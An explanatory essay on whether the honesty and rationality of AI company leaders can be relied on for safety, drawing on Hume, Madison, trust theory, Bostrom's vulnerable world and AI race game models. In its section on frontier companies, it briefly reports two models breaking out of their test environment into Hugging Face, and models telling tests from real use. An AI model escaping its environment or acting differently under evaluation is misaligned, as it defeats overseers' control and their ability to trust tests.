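# Can human rationality and honesty be relied on to keep powerful technology safe?

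## What it means to rely on people to keep a technology safe

Some technologies can cause great harm if the people in charge of them are careless, and outsiders often cannot see what those people do or stop them. Societies then depend partly on the judgement and honesty of scientists, company leaders and officials. How far they can safely do so is an old question in political philosophy, and economists, psychologists and historians have studied parts of it in settings from laboratory experiments to arms races. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has made the question more urgent because a handful of companies build the most capable systems and write many of their own safety rules. Much depends on voluntary restraint, which means choosing not to take a profitable or strategically useful step even though no one could prevent it.

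### One skipped test, four explanations

In a hypothetical case, a company has built a new AI model. Its leaders have publicly promised to spend six weeks testing whether the model could help an untrained person make a biological weapon, and to delay the release if it could. They release the model without running the test.

Perhaps the leaders understood the danger and wanted to run the test, but a rival was about to release a similar model and they expected to lose customers and investors in those six weeks. Competitive pressure is the loss an actor expects if it is careful and its rivals are not. If the rival's leaders reason the same way, both companies skip the test, although both would have preferred that both run it. This is a collective action problem, where each actor's best choice leads to a result that all of them like less. Coordination would help, meaning a rule or agreement that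 binds both companies at once, with verification by an outsider that each company keeps it. More research on the danger would change little, because these leaders already believe the danger is real.

The leaders may instead have sincerely thought the test pointless, assuming that this model would turn out harmless because earlier ones had. Such errors may be random, with some companies too bold and others too timid. If the errors repeatedly lean the same way, they amount to a cognitive bias. The remedy in this case is better forecasting, for example by asking outside specialists for estimates and tracking how accurate past estimates were. Coordination would not help this company, because two firms that both think a test is useless will readily agree to drop it.

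A third possibility is that the leaders' stake in the release shaped what they believed. They own shares, and the share price depends on the launch. They therefore have a conflict of interest, because they have a duty to judge fairly and a personal stake in the answer. A conflict of interest is not misconduct, and someone who has one may still judge well. But it can lead to motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence so as to reach the conclusion one wants, usually without noticing. Extra data may not fix this, since the same people will interpret it. Giving the decision to an independent person, whose income does not depend on the launch, might fix it.

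Finally, the leaders may have known that the model was dangerous and lied about it, or never meant to run the test when they promised to. In that case they lacked good faith, which means saying what one believes and intending to do what one promises. The usual remedy for lying is inspection backed by sanctions, which are penalties for breaking a rule or promise. An independent adviser would not be enough if the leaders chose which documents the adviser saw.

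An outsider who knows only that the company skipped the test cannot tell which explanation is right, and more than one may apply. If the leaders say that their rival would have released a dangerous model anyway, they may be describing competitive pressure accurately. They may also be misjudging what the rival would do, believing what is convenient, or making an excuse they do not believe themselves. One way to distinguish these explanations is to ask what would have changed the decision. Leaders who really acted under competitive pressure would run the test once their rival had to run it too.

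### Rationality and honesty

Many people would call the company's decision irrational whatever the reasons for it. Philosophers use the word more narrowly, in two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes instrumental rationality as taking suitable means to one's ends. The course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011) reproduces the philosopher Thomas Kelly's definition of epistemic rationality as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable.

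The encyclopedia's entry gives the example of someone who wants a gin and tonic and mixes tonic with petrol from a bottle they believe holds gin. The action fits the person's aim and belief, but the belief is false. Whether the belief was also irrational depends on the evidence. If the label read "gin", the drinker made a reasonable mistake, and the leaders who misjudged their model may have made one too.

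"Irrational" is an especially poor description of what happens under competitive pressure. The leaders in that case have well-founded beliefs about the danger and about their rival, and they choose what is best for their company given what the rival will do. David Hume saw this difficulty in the eighteenth century. In *Internet Capital*, the political theorist Russell Hardin (2004) quotes Hume's remark that he would be "the cully of my integrity" (a cully is a dupe) if he alone held back while everyone else did as they liked. A century earlier, Thomas Hobbes had gone further and thought it wrong for a person to follow the rules of peace alone, since the others would prey on that person. Both expected people to keep such rules once a government enforced them, and Hume thought that a group small enough for everyone to watch everyone else could keep them without a government. Calling the leaders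 irrational suggests the wrong remedy, because they already think clearly and lessons in reasoning will not help them.

A choice can be rational in this sense and still be wrong. The encyclopedia's entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button will do it. Pressing the button fits his aims perfectly, but on any theory that ties reasons to what is really valuable, he ought not to press it. The claim that the leaders acted rationally also depends on facts about them. If a catastrophe would ruin them too, and they think it likely enough, going ahead may be irrational even by their own standards.

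Honesty is also distinct from accuracy, since an honest person says what she believes, whether or not it matches the facts. The leaders who misjudged their model were honest but inaccurate when they told the public that it was safe, and a liar who is wrong about the danger may say something true by accident. When someone's stake has shaped her beliefs through motivated reasoning, she can still report them sincerely, so a check on whether she is lying would find nothing.

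### Reliance and trust

Trust also differs from reliance. The philosopher Annette Baier illustrated this in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) with a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may go on shopping there, relying on the new security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper to take precautions to protect his profits. They trust the shopkeeper only if they also count on his good will, believing that he doesn't want them to come to harm. People are disappointed when reliance fails, but they can feel betrayed when trust fails. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have been disappointed if he overslept, but he would not have let them down.

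Hardin based trust on self-interest instead. He argued that I trust you when I am confident that you value our continuing relationship enough to make my interests part of your own, which he called encapsulated interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes objections to both Hardin's view and Baier's. The objection to Hardin uses the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them near for his sexual daydreams. His conduct is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew the reason. The objection to Baier is that people seem to trust strangers without assuming any good will. Katherine Hawley denies that the difference between trust and reliance has to do with motives at all, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*.

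Safety policy can be made without settling this dispute. The public can rely on a company whose leaders it does not trust if something else, such as the threat of a fine, keeps their conduct steady. Hardin's own account also implies that trust is limited. Nobody can have a close, continuing relationship with vast numbers of people, and even people in such a relationship hesitate when the stakes are large. He asks whom you would sell your house to in exchange for a legally unenforceable promise of monthly payments for twenty years. Where trust is too weak, he writes, people turn to devices such as third-party certification.

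Two points from the philosophical literature bear on the skipped test. Trust requires confidence in a person's competence as well as her willingness, so evidence that a company's leaders are decent people is not enough. Trust also involves leaving the other person some freedom, so past a certain point, more monitoring means less trust. Inspection is therefore mostly a substitute for trust. A partial exception is what philosophers call therapeutic trust, as when parents lend a teenager the car despite their doubts, hoping that being trusted will make the teenager more responsible. One could defend companies' voluntary pledges on the same grounds, though much more damage would follow if the companies failed to live up to that trust.

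### The frontier AI companies and their promises

A frontier AI company builds the most capable general AI models, which can write text and software, answer expert questions and increasingly carry out tasks on their own. American frontier companies include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. DeepSeek is one of several Chinese developers of general models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

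Bengio and colleagues sort the possible harms from AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use covers fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. Malfunctions range from fabricated information to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to think and choose for themselves. Testing is becoming harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so even a company that tests in good faith may miss a dangerous ability.

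In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time were not capable enough to escape control in this way. In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who led work on the EU's AI Act in the European Parliament, later complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a Chinese-language report for the business outlet Yicai.

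As his complaint suggests, so much of AI safety rests on promises partly because the companies hold most of the information and have commercial reasons to keep it private. Another reason is the speed of development. Lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may leave the public exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and describe risk management in the field as largely voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, which are policies on which dangerous abilities to test for and what to do if they find them.

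The United States has so far kept to self-regulation, in which an industry writes, applies and enforces its own rules. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The text left open whether the steps should later become law. In December, the six companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the auditors have no deadline for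 finishing their work. In the same week, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of another set of promises, the ten Dumfries House Principles (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

A promise becomes a credible commitment when others have reason to believe it because whoever made it would suffer for breaking it or cannot break it. The European Union has moved furthest toward this kind of commitment. Since 2 August 2026 its officials can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and restrict a model's access to the market. They can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways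 for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office's capacity is modest. Its unit that evaluates models has 36 people, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

### Researchers, companies and states

Restraint can succeed or fail among individuals, companies and states, and success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A researcher can refuse to work on a dangerous project, resign or warn the public, but her employer may replace her. A company can delay a release or decline to build a system, but a less careful rival may take its customers. A state can require all its companies to run a test, which removes the competitive pressure among them to skip it, but its leaders may then worry about companies in another country. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, for instance.

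Enforcement also differs between individuals, companies and states. A company can discipline its researchers, and a state can fine its companies. No authority can discipline powerful states in the same way, so agreements between them depend far more on verification and on each side's interest in maintaining the agreement. Evidence that individuals are honest therefore does not show that the organisations they work for will behave well. A company may break its promises even if most of its staff would have kept their own.

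### What different kinds of evidence can show

No single method could establish why the company in the invented case skipped its test, let alone how common each explanation is. Philosophical argument can clarify what the public is entitled to expect of the leaders, and whether it is wise to design rules as if they might be scoundrels, but it cannot show how many of them are. A mathematical model can prove that rational and honest companies would skip the test under stated conditions, for example when a short lead over a rival is valuable enough. Finding out whether real companies meet those conditions requires measurement.

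Experiments can isolate a cause. A psychologist can pay a randomly chosen half of the participants for reaching a certain conclusion and see whether their judgements shift. The stakes are usually small, though, and few participants run anything like an AI company. Forecasting records test judgement directly by comparing what people expected with what happened, but they are least informative about disasters too rare for anyone to build up a record.

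Studies of other industries involve real money and real harm, and they can compare inspectors paid by a firm with independent ones. But it is hard to know how far their results apply to AI, and researchers mostly hear about misconduct that has been exposed. The history of science and of arms control can show that restraint is possible, because one clear case is enough. It is weaker evidence of how likely restraint is, because there are few cases and historians cannot rerun them to find out whether the scientists or governments would have stopped anyway.

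Checks on the AI companies themselves bear most directly on the question. Anyone can compare a company's published promise with its conduct. A mismatch shows that the company broke its promise but doesn't rule out any of the four explanations. The best evidence about motives often comes from people who were present when the company made its decisions. They can reveal that the leaders privately feared the model, or never discussed the danger. But former employees may have grievances, current ones have salaries and shares to protect, and those who speak from either group are not a random sample of the staff.

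## Arguments for designing rules as if people cannot be trusted, and the replies

Anyone who writes rules for a dangerous technology has to decide how much good character to assume. David Hume, James Madison and Immanuel Kant all advised assuming very little, though none of them thought most people were wicked.

### Knaves, angels and devils

Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), endorsed the maxim of earlier political writers that whoever designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave, meaning someone who pursues only his private interest. The constitution should then make it in even a greedy person's interest to serve the public. Hume found it strange that the maxim could be "true in politics" and yet "false in fact", and he explained this by how people behave in groups. Honour restrains individuals, but members of a party can count on their own side's approval for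 whatever helps it, and they soon learn to ignore everyone else. A body that votes by majority will also act selfishly once self-interest sways the majority, even if the other members are public-spirited.

Hume's argument relied partly on honest people. The House of Commons controlled the king's money and could have taken all his powers, but had not. He explained that the crown had many offices to give away, so the members who wanted one and the "honest and disinterested" members would together protect the constitution.

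In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison applied similar reasoning to the proposed Constitution of the United States: "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He saw elections as the main control on the government. As a further precaution, he wanted officials in each branch to have the legal means and a personal motive to resist the other branches. This works only if rivals gain by stopping one another, as a court does when it defends its powers against a president. Competition among companies weakens restraint instead, unless someone gives them a reason to expose each other's lapses.

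A week later, in *Federalist No. 55*, Madison wrote that human depravity calls for some distrust, but that other human qualities justify some confidence, and a republic needs those qualities more than any other form of government does. He pointed to the Congress of the Revolutionary War, which had met in secret while deciding the country's fate and had not betrayed it. *Federalist No. 57*, by either Madison or Alexander Hamilton, adds that people respond to honour and esteem apart from self-interest.

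Kant took this argument furthest in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), where he claimed that even a nation of devils could organise a state, provided that they were rational. The devils all need general laws to survive, but each is secretly inclined to exempt himself. A good constitution would set their selfish aims against each other, so that in public they behaved as if they had no evil intentions. *Evil, yet righteous* (Bark, 2025) argues that this solution depends on coercive law, and that Kant did not expect self-interest alone to make the devils cooperate. Kant also thought that even well-meaning, law-abiding people need a state to settle the disagreements they will have about their rights, so he did not assume that human beings are evil. On this view, outside rules for a company need not imply that its leaders are dishonest.

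### Small risks that add up

Citizens can often notice an abuse of political power and reverse it. Some modern writers worry about technologies with which a single failure could be final. Their argument has four premises:

1. One failure, deliberate or accidental, could cause a catastrophe from which the world would not recover.
2. Several actors will hold the technology for a long time.
3. Each of them has some chance of failing in any given year.
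4. Small chances add up to a large one if people take them often enough.

If all four are true, catastrophe can become likely even though nearly everyone behaves well nearly all the time. The physician John Sotos put this reasoning into a formula in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017). If E actors each have a probability P of triggering a catastrophe in any year, the chance that none of them triggers one in y years is (1 − P) raised to the power E × y. With ten actors, each with a 1% annual risk, over 30 years, that is 0.99 to the power 300, or about 5%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 95%.

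That figure depends heavily on the assumptions, as the following variations on the same example show.

| Assumption | Chance of at least one failure in 30 years |
|---|---|
| Ten independent actors, 1% a year each | 95% |
| The same, but 0.1% a year each | 26% |
| The same, but 0.01% a year each | 3% |
| Nine perfectly safe actors and one with a 10% annual risk | 96% |
| Ten actors at 1% who all fail together or not at all | 26% |
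| Ten actors whose risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth every year | 62% |
| Ten actors who share a risk of either 0.1% or 1.9%, with equal odds | 63% |

One reckless actor can cancel out the care of nine others, so a high average level of decency offers little protection. The overall risk also depends on whether the actors fail independently. If every company relies on the same flawed safety test, their failures will tend to coincide, which makes it more likely that a given year passes without any. Competitive pressure also links the actors, but it raises the risk that each of them takes. When well-meaning actors each decide alone whether to go ahead, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

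The risk may not stay constant either. If people learn quickly enough, the cumulative chance of a failure need never approach certainty. If each actor's risk falls by a tenth every year, for example, that chance never rises much above 63%, however long the technology exists. But the technology's spread may outweigh learning. Sotos calculates that a civilisation's median survival time would fall from 600 years to about 190 if the number of dangerous actors grew by 1% a year.

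He also assumes that the first failure ends everything, and he ignores the effect of near misses. This is too pessimistic for most accidents. If the world could recover from each failure, ten actors, each with a 1% chance of failure per year, would produce about three failures in 30 years on average, and people could change the rules after the first. The argument is strong only for harms that would leave no one able to change the rules.

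The greatest difficulty is that nobody knows the annual risk. Sotos writes that any spread of risks around the average makes survival less likely. This is correct when the actors differ from each other, but uncertainty about a risk they all share makes survival more likely. In the example, it lowers the chance of catastrophe from 95% to 63%. History does not settle the figure. Sotos counts only two people who can end civilisation with nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia. Even if each post had carried a 1% annual risk for seventy years, the world would still have had about a one-in-four chance of surviving. For biotechnology he counts the roughly 180,000 people who published at least five papers on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, but the weapon he imagines is based on a technique that no one has yet described.

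*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that a very low risk estimate deserves suspicion because it holds only if the reasoning behind it is sound. Suppose a company replies that its experts put the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their reasoning contains a serious error, and the risk would then be one in a hundred, the overall risk is about one in 100,000, ten thousand times the experts' estimate. Alarming estimates call for the same caution, because they also rest on models that may be wrong.

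### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known version of this argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which do some harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

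Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals from committing serious crimes, and no one can reliably solve global coordination problems. People also have varied motives. Many are largely self-interested, and a few, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

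Civilization can be vulnerable to a technology even if few people are malicious. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, the few people willing to cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves (the "apocalyptic residual") would be enough to destroy hundreds of cities. If the state that struck first in a nuclear war could expect to survive, fear might drive quite ordinary leaders to strike. Honest experts can also be wrong. Before the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, American scientists calculated a yield of 6 megatons and thought it would be no more than 8. The bomb yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two forms of lithium in it would not contribute.

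Bostrom concludes that only much stronger preventive policing and global governance could protect against the whole range of such dangers. He illustrates the policing with an imagined scheme in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI systems analyse the recordings, and officers intervene when they see something suspicious. At about $140 per person a year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. Such policing would do nothing about states with an incentive to attack each other, so he adds global governance. He leaves others to weigh most of the objections to both measures.

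Bostrom's critics have raised many objections. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, warn that a global security elite could pursue its own interests in the name of humanity. The forum post *On the vulnerable world hypothesis* argues that worldwide surveillance would make lasting totalitarian rule more likely. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, adds that the apocalyptic residual (the people willing to destroy civilisation) is not a fixed group. Totalitarian rule radicalises some of its victims, he argues, so surveillance might create more of the people it is meant to catch. This is a conjecture, since his main illustration is a character in a novel, but Bostrom's argument leaves the possibility out. Ćirković would rather map possible technologies in advance so that researchers could identify the dangerous ones and avoid them.

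A commenter on another forum post, *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, defended Bostrom by pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently deadly technology exists. Even then, surveillance may not be the only remedy, since good enough vaccines could also stop an engineered pandemic. The reasoning about accumulating risk also applies to the people doing the surveillance. A world government with these powers would have some chance of becoming tyrannical every year, and its citizens might never be able to remove it.

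### Moral enhancement

In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu proposed changing people as well as rules. They argued that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, so people care most about those close to them and about the near future, and feel little responsibility for harms they contribute to only slightly. Modern technology lets people harm strangers across the world and future generations, and voters with the same limitations are slow to support the necessary sacrifices. They therefore called for research into moral enhancement, using drugs or genetic methods alongside education to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice.

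The philosopher John Harris objected that this would take away people's freedom to do wrong, and that doing right has little value without that freedom. Persson and Savulescu replied that a person made kinder by a drug need not be less free than a person born kind. The practical objections are harder to answer. The hormone oxytocin seemed to increase trust in some experiments, but in others it made people favour their own group. Persson and Savulescu also acknowledged that the people who developed and administered the treatments would have the same moral flaws as everyone else.

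Even a treatment that worked might achieve little against the rarest and most dangerous people. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of these people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would make technologies that anyone can use only 5% or 10% less dangerous. No one knows whether a catastrophe would take one such person or thousands, and halving their number helps only if it brings it below the threshold. He is more hopeful where a few states hold the technology, since making even some of them more peaceful could help a great deal. The same would be true of a handful of AI companies, and choosing their leaders carefully would be far easier than altering human nature.

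### When distrust drives out good motives

Hume's maxim does harm if treating people as knaves makes them behave worse. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey argued in 1997 that a constitution designed for knaves drives out civic virtue. Economists call it crowding out when an outside reward or penalty weakens a person's own reasons for doing the right thing.

The most famous evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a study of ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind with the children when parents arrived late. For four weeks the researchers only counted the late parents. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child, less than 1% of the monthly fee, for arriving more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not. Lateness at those six rose over several weeks to almost twice its earlier level, and it did not fall when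 they dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

One explanation is that parents had felt bad about imposing on the teachers and now saw the extra time as something they had paid for. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggested that parents had not known what would happen if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. If guilt had been keeping parents punctual, a fine could do lasting damage to their motives. If they had overestimated the consequences, a large fine, which the experiment did not include, might have worked.

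Other cases suggest that people respond to what a rule implies about them. In 1993 Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked residents of a Swiss village whether they would accept a nuclear waste site nearby. About 51% said yes, but only about 25% did when the question included compensation. The economist Samuel Bowles describes how Boston's fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and docked the pay of firefighters who exceeded it. The number calling in sick over Christmas and New Year rose tenfold. The Swiss result comes from a hypothetical question and the Boston one from a single labour dispute, so neither shows how common the effect is.

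The philosopher Philip Pettit advised designers to start with the people already inclined to comply, by selecting suitable people for a post and using checks that honest people would find reasonable. Routine inspections of every company, for example, don't single any of them out for suspicion. He advised keeping severe penalties in reserve for the occasional knave. The form of the penalty also matters, because a company that would treat a modest fine as a cost of doing business cannot pay to avoid an order to withdraw a model.

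Rules can crowd out good motives, which is a serious objection to clumsy rules but a weaker one to rules in general. Crowding out requires a good motive to begin with, and competitive pressure may already have overridden that motive. If a single failure would be catastrophic, it may also be worth losing some goodwill among careful actors to stop a reckless one.

### Communities that police themselves

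The political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged the assumption that people who share a resource will ruin it unless a government controls them or someone divides it into private property. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she described communities that had managed pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems themselves, some for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined offenders and kept half of the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

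At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots for fishing spots each September and then moved along one spot every day, which gave everyone a turn at the best ones. Anyone who took another person's spot would meet its rightful user, who had good reason to complain, so the fishers hardly needed inspectors.

Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that the users had helped to write, monitors who answered to the users, and sanctions that started small and grew with repeated offences. She also described fisheries where users failed to agree and overfished. The lasting arrangements count against the need for a central enforcer, but they do not show that people can do without verification or sanctions. Laboratory experiments also find that many people will pay to punish those who take more than their share.

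Frontier AI companies resemble the successful communities Elinor Ostrom studied in that they are few and deal with each other repeatedly. But fishers in Alanya can see when someone takes their assigned spot, while a company can train a model in private. Light penalties for first offences, which those communities used, are also a poor fit for a technology whose first serious accident might be irreversible. Companies could still borrow the idea behind Alanya's rotation of fishing spots by giving rivals both the access and the incentive to check each other's work.

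### Fallible regulators

If people in companies cannot be trusted, the same suspicion must apply to their regulators. Madison wanted a government that could control itself as well as the governed. Officials may lack expertise, want to avoid conflict or hope for a job in the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation and shape it to their own benefit.

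In 1969 another economist, Harold Demsetz, criticised what he called the "nirvana" approach, which rejects an imperfect institution because it falls short of an ideal one. In *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025), the legal scholar Jiawei Zhang applies three of the errors Demsetz identified to AI: assuming that government must do better because companies do badly, ignoring the costs of a new rule, and judging policies by how well they would work if people were different. Zhang argues that governments often know less than companies and react more slowly, and that self-regulation sometimes works, especially when users can see the improvement.

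That condition limits the defence of self-regulation. Users can tell when a chatbot gives bad answers and switch to a rival, but they cannot see whether a company skipped testing whether the chatbot could help someone make biological weapons. Demsetz's standard also applies to self-regulation, because a plan that relies on companies to hold back voluntarily under competitive pressure may assume that people could be different.

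A fair comparison depends on how much a regulator, with its actual staff and incentives, would reduce the danger. The EU's model-evaluation unit of 36 people will miss things, but inspectors can be useful without catching everything. In the example of ten actors, each with a 1% annual risk, inspectors who prevented half of all failures would lower the chance of catastrophe over 30 years from 95% to 78%. Preventing nine in ten would lower it to 26%.

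## Models of competition among rational and honest actors

The calculations about accumulating risk took each actor's chance of causing a disaster as given. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can help explain why that chance might be high. In most of the models below, nobody lies or has a cognitive bias, yet companies and states often take risks that all of them would rather avoid.

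### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two AI companies are each about to release a model and can either test it carefully or race to release it first. In each cell of the table, the first number is Company A's payoff and the second is Company B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose two actors, A and B, each choose whether to race or be careful. A does better by racing whatever B does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true of B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known collective action problem. Reassuring A that B will be careful does not help, because A would still gain by racing.

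The situation changes if the 3s and 4s trade places, so that each company likes mutual care best of all.

| Stag hunt | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The stag hunt is named for hunters who can catch a stag only together, though each can catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, meaning combinations of choices in which no player gains by changing only their own. In one, both companies are careful, and in the other, both race. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both to race.

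Being careful is still risky in a stag hunt. If A thinks that B will be careful with probability p, A expects 4p from being careful and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing. Being careful is the better choice only if p is more than two-thirds. A company that is 60% sure its rival will be careful expects 2.4 from being careful and 2.6 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both be careful and its rival may prefer that too.

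In a stag hunt, good evidence about the rival's intentions can be enough to bring about mutual care, but in the prisoner's dilemma someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 1.5 for racing would turn the first table into a stag hunt, because racing alone would then yield 2.5, less than the 3 from mutual care. Only a penalty of more than 2 would make care the better choice whatever the rival did.

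Some company leaders have described preferences that fit a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, said he would also prefer that, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

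### How dangerous a race must be before pausing pays

Which of the two games the AI race resembles depends partly on how dangerous the AI is. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers two countries that could each build superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything. If neither builds it, both get 0. If one country builds it alone, that country gains W if the AI stays under control, but with probability q the AI escapes control and everyone loses D. Building alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD on average. When q exceeds W/(W + D), this is less than 0, so a country prefers to pause if its rival pauses.

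That threshold is 50% if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if disaster is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Below the threshold the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a stag hunt. The harm of losing the race does not affect the threshold, because nobody loses when both pause.

The risk of disaster affects how much trust a country needs. The post assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good and that two racing countries have equal chances of winning. Under these assumptions, a country should pause only if its confidence that the other will pause exceeds (1 − q)W/(qD), where q is the risk of disaster, W is how good winning is, and D is how bad disaster is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the country needs 90% confidence when the risk is 11%, but only 44% when the risk is 20%.

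Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, likewise call the race to superintelligence a trust dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also rejects the prisoner's dilemma, partly because one country's racing makes it more likely that its opponents will race. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks.)

Real rivals are rarely evenly matched. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a leading state and a lagging one, and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both states think a catastrophe would be bad enough, each pauses whatever the other does. If they fear it less than they fear the other's victory, both race, especially when they are close. Between these extremes, they may face a stag hunt, in which each prefers to pause only if the other does.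 Or the leader may pause while the laggard races, because the laggard sees a small chance of overtaking a careful opponent. Trust would not solve that last case, since the laggard would race even if it were certain that the leader would pause. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that human players may behave similarly.

### Racing to the precipice

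Companies can also choose how much safety to give up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Each of n teams has a capability, c, that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to μ, and picks a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

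A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster. A second parameter, μ, measures how much skill matters. When μ is small, a weak team can easily overtake a strong one by skimping on safety.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All of them are then in the same position and choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case it has now made a disaster more likely by ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the loss:

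se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(ne)

Since safety cannot exceed 1, the equilibrium is s = min(1, μ/(ne)). If μ and e are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. With two teams, each expects a payoff of 0.25, half of what it would get if both took full precautions.

Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

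| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

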